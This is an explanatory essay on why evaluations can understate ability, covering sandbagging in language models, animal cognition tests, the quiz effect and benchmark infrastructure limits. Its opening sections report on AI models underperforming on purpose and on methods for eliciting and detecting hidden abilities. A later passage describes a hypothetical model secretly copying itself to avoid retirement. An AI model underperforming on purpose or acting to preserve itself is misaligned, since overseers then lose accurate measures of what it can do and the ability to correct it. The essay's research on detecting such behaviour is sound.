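AI researchers call deliberate underperformance *sandbagging*, a term from sport for playing below one's real level to gain an advantage later. According to *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026), earlier experiments showed that leading models can underperform selectively when told to, and that some have done so without being told. At least some of the uninstructed cases came from scenarios researchers had constructed, so those cases show that models can sandbag but not how often they do it in ordinary tests.

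The environment can also prompt an agent to underperform. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes models that did worse when the context suggested that a high score would have bad consequences. The effect was mostly absent on programming tasks, where the models wrote in their reasoning that they would underperform and then produced correct code. An evaluator who reads such a statement has good reason to investigate, but can't assume that the score is too low.

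Clinical psychologists face a similar problem with patients who may be exaggerating memory loss. In one test, the psychologist shows the patient 50 pictures, then pairs each with a new one and asks which of the two she saw before. Someone with no memory of the pictures would guess, and would get about 25 right. The probability of getting 15 or fewer right by guessing is about 1 in 300. A patient who scores that low almost certainly recognises many of the pictures and is choosing the wrong ones.

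The below-chance test seems less useful for language models. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) reports a pilot study in which researchers told small models to underperform on multiple-choice questions. No model scored significantly below chance in any of the 12 conditions. A score well below chance would still show that a model knows the answers, but a model that scores at chance may know them too.

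### Elicitation as a test of inability

Evaluators can also try to make the model succeed, using methods such as better prompts, better tools and further training. This is called *elicitation*. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) explains that a claim of inability is "only as good as the effort spent asking". If a model still fails after a serious attempt, the case that it lacks the ability is stronger.

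To find out how well elicitation works, researchers need models whose hidden abilities they already know. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to do a task well when the prompt contained a password and badly when it didn't. They then tried to recover the good performance without the password. Because they could test each model with the password, they knew what a complete recovery would look like.

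The researchers relied mainly on *fine-tuning*, further training on a set of examples. For programming and mathematics, a single correct demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries much less information than a full solution. Demonstrations from one subject usually unlocked the others too, even when each subject had its own password. Poor demonstrations worked less well, however many the researchers used.

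Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and training strengthens those a grader marks correct. This recovered most of the performance on programming but worked poorly on mathematics when the locked model started from a very low level. A model that almost never answers correctly gives the training almost nothing to strengthen. Evaluators would face this problem if they suspected an ability that no human has, because nobody could write demonstrations to train on instead.

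*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods for bringing out a model's hidden abilities. According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), prompting and fine-tuning could both do this, but only fine-tuning worked on programming tasks. The 2026 paper also reports that activation steering, which adds a fixed push to a model's internal activity as it runs, failed.

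Le and colleagues then found a version of steering that works. They recorded the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally, when it answered honestly and when it held back, and found the direction in which the two sets differed. If h is the list of activations, v is that direction (with length 1) and t is the position along v in honest answers, their method replaces h with h − (h·v)v + tv. This changes the model's current position along v to the honest one. Across eleven password-locked models, the method recovered between 94% and 101% of the gap between locked and unlocked scores, about as much as fine-tuning did.

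The researchers' explanation of the earlier failure matters for interpreting any negative result. In one small model, the position was −28 when the ability was locked and 68 when it was unlocked. As the researchers moved the position from the first value towards the second, accuracy stayed low until around 61% of the way, then rose steeply. Moving it to zero covers only 29% of the distance, which is too little to unlock the ability. An evaluator who stopped at zero could easily have concluded that the model lacked the ability, although moving the position further unlocked it.

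The method needs examples of honest behaviour, which for the eleven models came from runs with the password that an outside evaluator wouldn't have. It also failed on models that had undergone *circuit-breaking*, a kind of training that disrupts a model's internal activity every time it runs. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports that fine-tuning was still the most widely adopted method.

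### Did training reveal the ability or teach it?

A model's score can rise after fine-tuning because the training uncovered an existing ability or taught a new one. Researchers can check which happened in a password-locked model by using the password, but they have no such check for an ordinary model.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared a mixture of honest models and models that sandbagged, or deliberately underperformed, and another team tried to tell them apart. Prompting did not reliably bring out hidden performance. Training on a single correct demonstration restored full performance in every sandbagging model, but it also improved some honest models, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

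The number of demonstrations needed to raise a model's score is some evidence of whether it already had the ability. A model can learn from one worked solution what kind of answer the evaluator wants, but it can hardly learn mathematics from it. If one demonstration raises a model's score from 20% to 70% on a varied set of problems, the model probably had most of the ability already and may have been sandbagging or misunderstood the format. If the same rise takes 50,000 demonstrations, the training may well have taught the model something new.

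The demonstration also had to come from the task being tested. Taylor and colleagues found that demonstrations from tasks on which the models weren't sandbagging didn't help, and neither did training against refusals. This fits with the earlier experiments, where fine-tuning on one locked subject carried over to others, but examples from a subject that was never locked did little. So an evaluator who has stopped a model from refusing can't assume it is doing its best.

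Both groups warn that real models may be harder to unlock than the ones they built. Greenblatt and colleagues had trained their models to be good at the hidden task, which may have made the ability easier to recover. In a small experiment with models that had the lock from the start of training, unlocking took two to four times as much data. Taylor and colleagues had only two sandbagging models in their final game, both made from the same original model.

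### Effort and refusal depend on the environment

People work harder in some surroundings than in others. *When cooperation begets cooperation* describes Mas and Moretti's study of supermarket cashiers, which used scanning rates recorded by the tills. When colleagues who were on average 10% more productive joined a shift, the slow cashiers worked about 4% faster. The fast cashiers didn't slow down beside slow ones. A manager measuring a slow cashier's effort would therefore have got different results depending on who else was working.

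A model's propensities can also change with its environment. Researchers often assess them with questionnaires, which describe a situation and ask the model what it would do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that the answers are unlikely to predict what the same model does as an agent. They compare the problem with personality testing, where an extraversion questionnaire is useful only if people with high scores also behave more like extraverts.

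They illustrate the problem with a model that works inside an AI company. In the questionnaire, the model reads a short paragraph saying that the company will retire it tomorrow and that it has a chance to copy itself in secret, and then answers whether it would do so. An agent in that position would see much less clear input, which might include messages about lunch, a fire safety policy, some files and a cheerful email about an upgrade to a new model. Nobody would point out that the upgrade meant its own retirement, or offer copying as one of two options.

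Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young identify four differences between a model answering a questionnaire and a model acting as an agent. The agent receives longer and messier *inputs*. Its *outputs* are actions it has to put together itself, whereas a questionnaire usually offers a few ready-made answers. It *interacts* continually with an environment that responds to its actions. Its *internal processing* also differs, because a harness may prompt it to plan and give it a memory. Any of these differences could lead the model to act differently from how it said it would, even if its questionnaire answer was an honest prediction.

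Their most direct evidence concerns refusals. In several studies they cite, models that usually refused harmful requests in conversation often carried out the same kind of request as agents, even without a trick to get round their training. In another study, standard safety training fixed a model's behaviour in conversation but not in agentic tasks. They also cite results in which a harness greatly improved a model's score, such as a rise from about 7% to 74% on a number puzzle. Those results support their argument less strongly, because they show a change in what the model achieved rather than in what it tends to do.

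The paper calls its evidence preliminary and the question open. Questionnaires may still predict some propensities reasonably well, but the evidence gives evaluators a reason to check refusals and effort in the harness that people will use. A model that refuses a task in a chat window may not refuse it when it has a terminal and a list of files.

### What a failed elicitation shows

A failed attempt to elicit an ability is stronger evidence that a model lacks it when the method is more likely to work on models that have it. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has some ability. She uses a method that elicits the ability in 90% of models that have it and never in models that don't. If the method fails, the probability that the model has the ability falls to about 9% (0.05/0.55). If the method works on only 30% of models that have the ability, the probability falls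 only to about 41% (0.35/0.85).

An evaluator can estimate how often a method brings out hidden abilities by trying it on password-locked models, which is probably the best use of those models. But if real hidden abilities are harder to bring out, a 90% success rate on locked models overstates how well the method works in real cases. Repeating the same method may not help much. If reinforcement learning fails because the model never produces a correct answer, a second run will probably fail for the same reason. A different method, such as training on expert demonstrations, would be a better check.

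She must also be able to recognise success. *What Lies Beyond Perception* notes that replacing the judge can change a benchmark score even when the model's answers stay the same. If her grader rejects good answers, elicitation can succeed without her noticing.

Even a thorough attempt shows only what an agent can do under the conditions tested. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that fine-tuning doesn't show what a model could do with new tools or a better harness.

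How long evaluators should try to elicit an ability depends on the decision their results will inform. A developer about to release a model to millions of users should try for longer than a company choosing a model for its own staff, because some of those users will try for much longer than the evaluators did.

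## How have tests misjudged animals and people?

Researchers cannot tell an animal such as a gibbon to do its best. If they suspect that it is more able than its score indicates, they have to change the test, perhaps by making the equipment easier to handle or by giving the animal a better reason to try. Several species that had failed a test passed after such a change.

### Gibbons and flat strings

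Gibbons once had a reputation for being much less intelligent than the great apes, partly because they did badly on string-pulling tests. In these tests, an experimenter ties food to the far end of a string and leaves the near end within the animal's reach. Many monkeys and apes pull the food in. Gibbons mostly didn't, and researchers took this as a sign that they didn't see the connection between the string and the food.

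In 1967 the psychologist Benjamin Beck pointed to a simpler explanation. Earlier experimenters had laid the strings flat on a surface, where gibbons have trouble picking them up because their long, hook-like hands are suited to swinging from branches. When Beck raised the strings so the gibbons could grasp them easily, they pulled in the food.

Raising a string makes it easier to grasp, but the animal still has to realise that pulling it will bring the food closer, so Beck's result is good evidence against the earlier conclusion. If he had pushed the food to within the gibbons' reach, their success would have shown nothing about what they understood.

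### Elephants with sticks and a box

Researchers had also reported that elephants were poor at *insight*, which roughly means solving a problem suddenly, without trial and error. Some proposed that the cause was the elephant's brain, whose neurons are larger and less densely packed than a primate's and might process information more slowly.

For *Insightful Problem Solving in an Asian Elephant*, Foerder, Galloway and colleagues (2011) gave bamboo sticks to three elephants at the National Zoo in Washington and put fruit out of reach on the other side of the bars. None reached for the fruit with a stick, although they used the sticks to scratch themselves, hit the floor and pry at the doors.

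The researchers then moved the test outdoors. They hung a branch baited with fruit above the elephants' reach and provided the sticks and something to stand on. The two adult females had a metal tub that keepers had trained them to stand on. Kandula, a seven-year-old male, had a plastic cube that he already knew as a toy. For six sessions he sniffed and reached for the food. He moved the cube in two of those sessions, but never towards the branch. In the seventh session he rolled the cube under the branch, put his front feet on it and took the food. The next day he used the cube nine times, once to reach blossoms on a tree at the edge of the yard.

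Foerder and colleagues think the sticks were the problem. An elephant finds and examines food by smell and touch, using the tip of its trunk. When it holds a stick, the tip curls backwards and may close, so the elephant can no longer smell or feel the food. The cube brought Kandula's trunk closer to the food and left the tip free. This would explain why he ignored the sticks even outdoors, but the researchers didn't test the explanation separately. They had also removed the bars and moved the food overhead.

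The females never moved the tub in 28 sessions. But when one of them, Kandula's mother, was an adolescent, observers several times saw her move objects and stand on them to reach things. Her failure is therefore poor evidence that she could not do it. She may have lost interest, or the tub may have suited her less well than the cube suited her son. If the researchers had tested only the two females, they would probably have recorded another failure for the species.

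### Elephants and a larger mirror

In the *mark test*, which the psychologist Gordon Gallup developed in 1970, a researcher puts a mark on an animal where it can see the mark only in a mirror. If the animal looks in the mirror and then touches the mark on its own body, it probably recognises itself. In 1989 Daniel Povinelli reported that two Asian elephants had shown no sign of recognising themselves, although they could use a mirror to find hidden food. The mirror was small for an elephant, and they could not reach it.

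Joshua Plotnik and two colleagues tried again at the Bronx Zoo in 2006, with a mirror large enough to show a whole elephant and sturdy enough for the animals to touch. *Legal Personhood for Animals* recounts that one elephant, Happy, passed the mark test by repeatedly touching a visible mark on her head with her trunk. The researchers had also put an invisible mark on the other side of her head, so the feel or smell of the paint was unlikely to explain what she did.

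Plotnik and his colleagues used a larger mirror, but they also let the elephants get close to it and tested different animals. Their result therefore doesn't show how much the mirror's size mattered, although people often credit it. One of their elephants passed the test and the others didn't. An elephant might recognise itself and still ignore the mark, since elephants regularly cover themselves in mud and dust.

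Dale and Plotnik (2017), in *Elephants know when their bodies are obstacles to success*, tested elephants without a mirror. The elephants had to step onto a mat, pick up a stick tied to the mat and pass the stick to an experimenter, which they could do only after getting off the mat. They got off significantly more often than in control trials where they could pass the stick without moving. This suggests that they understood their weight was in the way, because elephants that simply liked stepping off mats would have done so equally often in both conditions. But knowing that one's body is an obstacle is a different ability from recognising one's face, so the mat test doesn't show whether the elephants that failed with a mirror could recognise themselves.

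### Chimpanzees that compete for food

Researchers have also tested whether chimpanzees know what others can see. *Cues that chimpanzees do and do not use to find hidden objects* (Call, Agnetta and Tomasello, 2000) describes one common test. A human hides food in one of several containers and gives the chimpanzee a hint, for example by staring at the right one, and the chimpanzee then chooses a container. Call (2001) mentions two studies that used choices of this kind and found no clear evidence that chimpanzees understand the link between seeing and knowing.

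According to Kaminski, Call and Tomasello (2008), almost all the negative results came from tasks in which the chimpanzee had to communicate cooperatively with a human. But many of the more promising observations from the wild involved chimpanzees competing with one another. So in *Chimpanzees know what conspecifics do and do not see* (2000), Hare, Call and colleagues had a dominant and a subordinate chimpanzee compete for two pieces of food ("conspecifics" are members of the same species). The dominant took nearly all the food that it could easily see and reach, but the subordinate often got food when it had the better view, for instance when a barrier hid one piece from the dominant.

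The subordinate chimpanzee could have ended up with the hidden piece of food without knowing what the dominant saw, by watching where the dominant went and taking the other piece. In some trials the researchers therefore released the dominant only after the subordinate had chosen, and the subordinate still preferred the hidden piece. A follow-up study, *Do chimpanzees know what conspecifics know?* (Hare, Call and Tomasello, 2001), varied whether the dominant had watched the researchers hide the food. The subordinate was more likely to approach when the dominant had not watched.

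Sceptics reply that chimpanzees may have learned rules about how others behave, such as "leave food alone if a dominant is facing it", without understanding that others can see. In *Do chimpanzees know what others see*, Tomasello and Call (2006) object that such explanations are ad hoc, and that there is rarely evidence that the animals had the experiences needed to learn the rules. The objection is fair, but it doesn't rule out a learned rule in any particular experiment.

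A better answer is a test that a subject can't pass by following such a rule. Karg et al. (2015) describe one for infants, in which some children tried on an opaque blindfold and others a trick one they could see through. The children then watched a blindfolded adult turn towards an object. Those who had worn the opaque blindfold followed her gaze less. The adult behaved the same way for both groups, so the children must have drawn on their own experience of the blindfold. Karg et al. adapted the idea for chimpanzees. The animals didn't use their own experience when the task was to follow a human's gaze, but they did when they competed with a human for food.

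This also helps explain the earlier failures. The 2000 competition experiment changed several things at once, including the partner's species and the motive, and Hare et al. (2006) add that it avoided arbitrary cues such as masks. Karg et al. used a human in both of their tasks, so a human partner alone can't explain why chimpanzees fail.

### When does changing the test become teaching?

A tester who keeps changing a test until the animal passes may be teaching it the answer. *Insight in the Pigeon* (Epstein, 1984) showed how much training can matter. The pigeons had to push a box under a banana, climb onto it and peck the banana. Birds that had learned to climb and peck, but not to push, never pushed the box. Birds that had also learned to push, but aimlessly, pushed it all over the chamber, and one happened to stop in the right place after more than 14 minutes. A third group had learned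 to push the box towards a green spot on the wall, and solved the problem so efficiently that they seemed to have had an insight.

Foerder and colleagues argue that training can't explain what Kandula did, because nobody had taught him to move an object and then stand on it. Epstein's pigeons weaken this argument, because they could combine behaviours they had learned separately. Kandula had already learned to stand on a tub, and he had pushed objects before. But when the researchers replaced the cube with a tractor tyre, he rolled that under the food too, and he later did the same with a large ball. He also fetched the cube from a passageway where he couldn't see it from the entrance. Whatever he had learned beforehand, these results show that he could use movable objects to reach food in new situations.

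Whether he had an insight depends partly on how insight is defined. *The irreconcilability of insight* collects several definitions from animal studies, including one that describes insight as spontaneously connecting behaviours the animal already has. Epstein's successful pigeons would meet that definition.

A change can also make a test too easy. Researchers can check for this by asking whether the animal still needs the ability being tested or could now succeed with a simpler strategy. The head start in the chimpanzee experiment ruled out one such strategy by preventing the subordinate from watching the dominant and reacting. The invisible mark on Happy's head controlled for smell and touch. Mildener, Buchman and colleagues (2026) also used sham marks in *Evidence for mirror self-recognition in beluga whales*, and found that one of the four whales passed one of the initial mark tests in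 a series. Testers also have to avoid giving unintended hints like those people gave the horse Clever Hans.

An animal can also pass a test by luck. Suppose an animal without the ability has a 5% chance of passing any version of a test. If a researcher tries ten versions and the results are independent, the chance that it passes at least one is about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The researcher should therefore repeat the version it passed, preferably with animals that haven't seen the others.

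Some failures persist after researchers remove an obvious obstacle. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) gives the example of chimpanzees and language. Chimpanzees that grow up around English speakers don't learn to speak, but this might be because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky with a human family and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases, but never the grammar. This is better evidence that chimpanzees can't learn language than their failure to speak, because signing doesn't require a human vocal tract.

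### The quiz experiment

People can misjudge one another even when they know how a test works. Ross, Amabile and Steinmetz (1977), in *Social Roles, Social Control, and Biases in Social-Perception Processes*, studied this with a quiz. They put students in pairs and randomly made one the questioner and the other the contestant. The questioner wrote ten difficult general-knowledge questions, and the contestant answered about four correctly on average. Both then rated each other's general knowledge and their own, compared with other students. In a second experiment, observers rated them too. Russell (1992), in *The Correspondence Bias*, summarises the ratings:

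| Who gave the ratings | Questioner's knowledge | Contestant's knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Questioners | Average | Average |
| Contestants | Well above average | Well below average |
| Observers | Exceptional | Average |

The questioners could choose subjects they knew about, so the quiz never exposed the gaps in their knowledge. If the students had swapped roles, the contestants would have looked just as knowledgeable. The observers overrated the questioners but judged the contestants about right. An employer can make a similar mistake when hiring a star from a successful firm, which is one reason researchers study workers who change employers.

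Psychologists use the terms *correspondence bias* and *fundamental attribution error* for the tendency to credit or blame the person and overlook the situation. In 1967, Edward Jones and Victor Harris found that people who read or heard a statement took it as evidence of the speaker's own opinions, even after learning that the experimenter had dictated its content.

Later studies raised doubts about how general the bias is. In a 1981 study Russell describes, observers again rated the questioner's general knowledge higher, but they rated the two students almost identically on subjects the quiz hadn't covered, so they apparently hadn't concluded that the questioner knew more about everything. People may also use information because an experimenter gave it to them. In a 1984 study of assigned essays, 63% of the participants who knew the writers had no choice said the essays weren't useful for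 judging the writers' views, yet the participants still gave biased ratings.

The bias also depends on whether and when people learn who supplied the questions. In a 1985 experiment, it disappeared when participants heard before the quiz that somebody else had supplied them, and only shrank when they heard this afterwards. In a 1989 study, hearing it afterwards made no difference. Russell tested 100 students herself and found no bias when the experimenter had supplied the questions and the contestant got six right instead of four.

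*Social roles, social norms, and Self-presentation in the quiz effect* (1996) suggests another explanation, that contestants praise the questioner out of modesty. This may explain some of the contestants' ratings, but it is less convincing for the observers, who weren't rating themselves and still thought the questioner exceptional. The quiz effect seems real, but people don't ignore circumstances altogether. Anyone judging a score should probably find out who chose the questions before seeing the score.

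### Comparing people and machines under matched limits

When researchers compare people with machines, their choice of test can also favor one side. Cameron Buckner, in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, adds that researchers often score animals and machines against an inflated idea of what humans can do, a bias he calls *anthropofabulation*.

Firestone proposes that researchers borrow the methods psychologists use with infants and animals. They can place human limits on the machine, place the machine's limits on people, or give each a version of the task that suits it. His examples mostly concern neural networks that learn to label photographs. Someone can alter a photograph of a cat so slightly that people don't notice, but a network labels it a dog. Some researchers took this as evidence that humans and machines process information in very different ways.

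But a network receives every detail of the image file, whereas a person sees the image on a screen, through human eyes. Elsayed and colleagues (2018) therefore put a model of the human retina in front of several networks and looked for alterations that still fooled the networks. The alterations that worked gave the cat doglike features that people could see too, and people who saw the picture only briefly tended to call it a dog. So part of the apparent difference came from the eye. The experiment doesn't show that people would fall for the original, invisible alterations if they could see them, because the researchers had to create new ones.

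Firestone's second example puts people under a machine's constraints. Networks confidently give names such as "crossword puzzle" to some patterns that look meaningless to us. A person would call such a pattern black and white bars on a swirling background, but the network has to choose from a fixed list of labels. Zhou and Firestone (2019) made people choose from labels on the network's list, and the people agreed with the network more often than chance. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* challenges their analysis, but its reanalysis still found agreement above chance. Above-chance agreement is a modest result, because it requires only that some of the patterns look a little more like one label than another.

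People and machines can perform differently even when they are tested under the same limits. Firestone cites a study in which nine networks did little or no better than chance at judging whether two shapes were the same. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network still failed after a million. Neither eyesight nor a restricted list of labels could explain this gap. Even when a failure is real, the explanation for it can be wrong. Some researchers had suggested that such tasks require feedback connections, which these networks lacked, but Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) argue in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* that feedback might not be necessary.

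Testing people and machines under matched limits helps show whether they see in similar ways, but it is less useful to a company that wants to know whether someone could fool its security cameras. An attacker can exploit an alteration that no guard would notice, and a test with an artificial retina could hide that weakness.

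## Which test conditions limit what an AI agent shows?

An AI model usually starts each run with no memory of the last, so evaluators can change one condition and run the same tasks again. This is harder with animals. If researchers suspect that a small mirror held an elephant back, a second test with a larger mirror may not settle the question, because the elephant may have learned something from the first. The harness running an AI agent can also record every command the agent ran and every error it received. Evaluators can use repeat runs and these records to find out whether a limit is a *binding constraint*, meaning that relaxing it changes the result.

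| Limit | How it makes a run fail | What the record usually shows |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | The system kills a program that exceeds its allowance | An out-of-memory error, often during an installation |
| Time | The harness stops the agent before it has finished | A last step still under way and no final answer |
| Tokens | The model uses up its allowance for the run or for one reply | A run that ends while the agent is making progress, or a reply that breaks off |
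| The service that runs the model | It rejects requests or shortens replies | Error messages, or empty replies |
| Websites | A site refuses to load or asks for proof that the visitor is human | Repeated failed attempts to open a page |
| Scoring | The grader rejects a correct answer | A finished answer that fails a check the instructions never mentioned |

### Memory and processing power

Anthropic noticed that its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match those on the benchmark's public leaderboard. Its *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) traces the difference to how its computers enforced resource limits. Each task runs in a *container*, a sealed-off part of a computer with its own share of memory and processing power. One setting controls how much the system reserves for the container, and another controls how much the container can use before the system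 kills it. Anthropic had set both to the amount Terminal-Bench recommends, so a momentary spike in memory use could end a run. Up to 6% of tasks failed because of container errors, most of which were unrelated to the model's ability to solve the tasks. The leaderboard's computers let containers temporarily exceed the recommended amount.

To measure the effect, Anthropic ran the benchmark under six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts to no limit at all. The Claude model, the harness and the tasks stayed the same. Infrastructure errors fell at every step, from 5.8% under strict enforcement to 2.1% at three times the recommended resources and 0.5% with no limit. Between strict enforcement and three times the recommended resources, changes in the success rate were within the noise. Beyond that the success rate rose, and with no limit it was 6 percentage points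 higher than under strict enforcement.

Success hardly changed at first because most of the agents that had crashed still failed when they had a little more memory. Above three times the recommended amount, agents could do tasks that had been impossible before, such as installing large software packages or running test suites that need a lot of memory. Between that point and no limit, infrastructure errors fell by only 1.6 percentage points, while success rose by almost 4. Unless chance played a large part, more than half of the extra successes must have come from runs that would not have ended in an infrastructure error under the tighter limit. Perhaps the agents in those runs would have hit a memory error, switched to a worse method and submitted a wrong answer.

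One Terminal-Bench task, bn-fit-modify, involves fitting a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables depend on one another. Some AI models begin by installing the standard Python packages for data science. Under a tight memory limit, the container runs out of memory during installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics themselves using only Python's standard library, which takes far less memory. The memory limit can therefore determine which of two models looks better at statistics.

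The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where agents fix reported problems in open-source software. Anthropic ran 227 of the benchmark's problems ten times each, and five times the usual memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. These tasks need less memory, so the limit rarely constrained the agents. Anthropic found an effect in the same direction with its other models but didn't rigorously test other companies' models. It recommends being skeptical of leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their settings.

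All the failures Anthropic describes in detail involve memory. Too little processing power usually slows a program down without killing it, so it is more likely to be recorded as a lack of time.

### Time and tokens

Under a time limit, an agent's score depends on the speed of the model's servers as well as its own, because the clock keeps running while the agent waits for them to respond. Staff at Anthropic noticed that success rates varied with the time of day, probably because the servers respond more slowly when they are busy, although nobody measured this formally. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, write that when time limits cut many runs short, a small gain in efficiency can produce a large difference in accuracy.

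Evaluators also limit how many tokens a model may use in a run. Agents use tokens quickly because the harness usually sends much of the earlier conversation back to the model at every step. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the company Irregular with much larger budgets than usual. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and agents solved about 8% of its cybersecurity tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same amount, so raising it from 25 to 50 million tokens helped about as much as raising it from 1 to 2 million, at 25 times the extra cost. A run still cost only about $10 on average. Kirgis and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Folkerts and others that found the same pattern in cybersecurity agents.

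A fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares the fewest tokens any agent needed for a task with the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task took thousands of tokens, an hour-long task took millions, and a week's work took billions. No model completed "The Last Ones", a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens. The budget also changes AISI's estimate of the length of cybersecurity task that the best models complete 80% of the time, which rose from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. If the score is still rising when the tokens run out, it is only a lower bound on what the agent can do.

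McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested whether this holds outside cybersecurity. They gave six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 far more tokens than most published tests allow:

| Benchmark | Largest usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the experiment (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
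| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, and gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam varied widely between models. Scores on the two programming benchmarks rose little, partly because their usual budgets were already large. HealthBench is the clearest case of a token limit that didn't hold back performance, because even hundreds of times the usual budget made almost no difference.

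Besides changing the budget, the experiment let a model submit up to 999 answers and counted a task as solved if any of them was correct. In half of the runs, the harness also gave the model feedback on whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. A user who doesn't already know the answer can't give such feedback, so the lower figure is probably closer to what most users would see. Even that may be too high, since a user would still have to pick out the right answer from several.

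Scores can also stop rising for different reasons. On The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the newer Mythos Preview both stopped improving before the budget ran out. Sonnet 4.5 had probably reached the limit of its ability, while Mythos Preview had already completed most of the attack.

Both experiments relied on the harness to shorten old parts of the conversation, because a long run would otherwise exceed what the model can read at once. How a harness manages this memory also matters on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games.

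### The service that runs the model

Most evaluators don't run large models themselves. They send prompts to a provider, and several providers may offer the same open model. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, describes a test in which the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis gave OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b the same mathematics exam 32 times through each provider. The scores differed surprisingly between providers.

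*Why benchmarking is hard*, by Epoch AI, describes how faults at the company hosting a model can lower the model's score. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, tested several open models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. Some providers rejected requests because they were receiving too many. Others returned empty replies, or cut replies off at a shorter length than they advertised. Epoch AI retried each question up to three times and then counted any remaining error as a wrong answer. For its published results, it normally reruns questions until the errors are gone, which should remove much of this effect.

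Some faults don't produce an error message. When Epoch AI used Amazon's service through an intermediary, the service didn't receive the setting for how much gpt-oss should reason. The model performed equally well at the low, medium and high settings, and a single reply would not have revealed the fault. The choice of interface can also affect scores. The developer MiniMax reports that its model scored 23 points higher on a customer-service benchmark through the company's own interface than through the standard one.

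Epoch AI also found that providers ran the newer GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than established models such as Qwen3. Providers tend to fix such bugs over time, but the service is most likely to be faulty when a model has just come out, which is when people most want to see its scores.

### Blocked websites

Many sites use a CAPTCHA, a small puzzle meant to keep automated visitors out. Kirgis and colleagues cite research in which CAPTCHAs and pop-ups limited scores on web-browsing benchmarks even as the agents improved in other ways. Evaluators also block some sites so that agents can't look up the answers, but if they block too many, an agent may be unable to reach a page it needs. A customer whose agent will encounter CAPTCHAs in ordinary use should count the failures they cause, but not those caused by the evaluator's list of blocked sites.

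### Graders that reject correct answers

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems that engineers picked from SWE-bench because they looked fair. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company checked 138 of them that its o3 model didn't consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138.

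The most common flaw was a test that accepted only one way of writing the solution. In one task, an agent had to make a program called pylint read a certain kind of label in Python code. The tests tried to load a function called `get_annotation`, which the instructions never mentioned, so an agent that solved the problem with a function of any other name failed. Other tests checked for changes that nobody had requested. One task came from a software update that fixed three bugs, and the tests covered all three although the instructions described only one.

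The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI checked, which it chose because a model often failed them. It comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. A model that solved every other problem and none of those 82 would score about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so the benchmark had little room left to show further improvement, even if all the unchecked problems were sound.

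OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-Bench Pro, then also audited that benchmark. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. According to *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a software developer who had independently checked the whole set estimated that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable.

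A broken task doesn't always lower the score. The best models passed 80.3% of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks, which could not have happened if 30% of the tasks had been impossible to pass. Adding 30 points to a published score therefore wouldn't correct it. Some of the flawed tests checked too little, so incomplete solutions passed. Models may also have guessed what a strict test required, or seen the original solution in training.

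### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, researchers disagreed publicly about whether a failure came from the models or from the test. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) had given puzzles to reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 255 for 8 disks and 32,767 for 15.

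The researchers, at Apple, reported that accuracy collapsed at around 8 disks. Near that point, the models began to write shorter reasoning as the puzzles got harder, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the method didn't help. The researchers took these results as a sign of fundamental limits in how the models reason.

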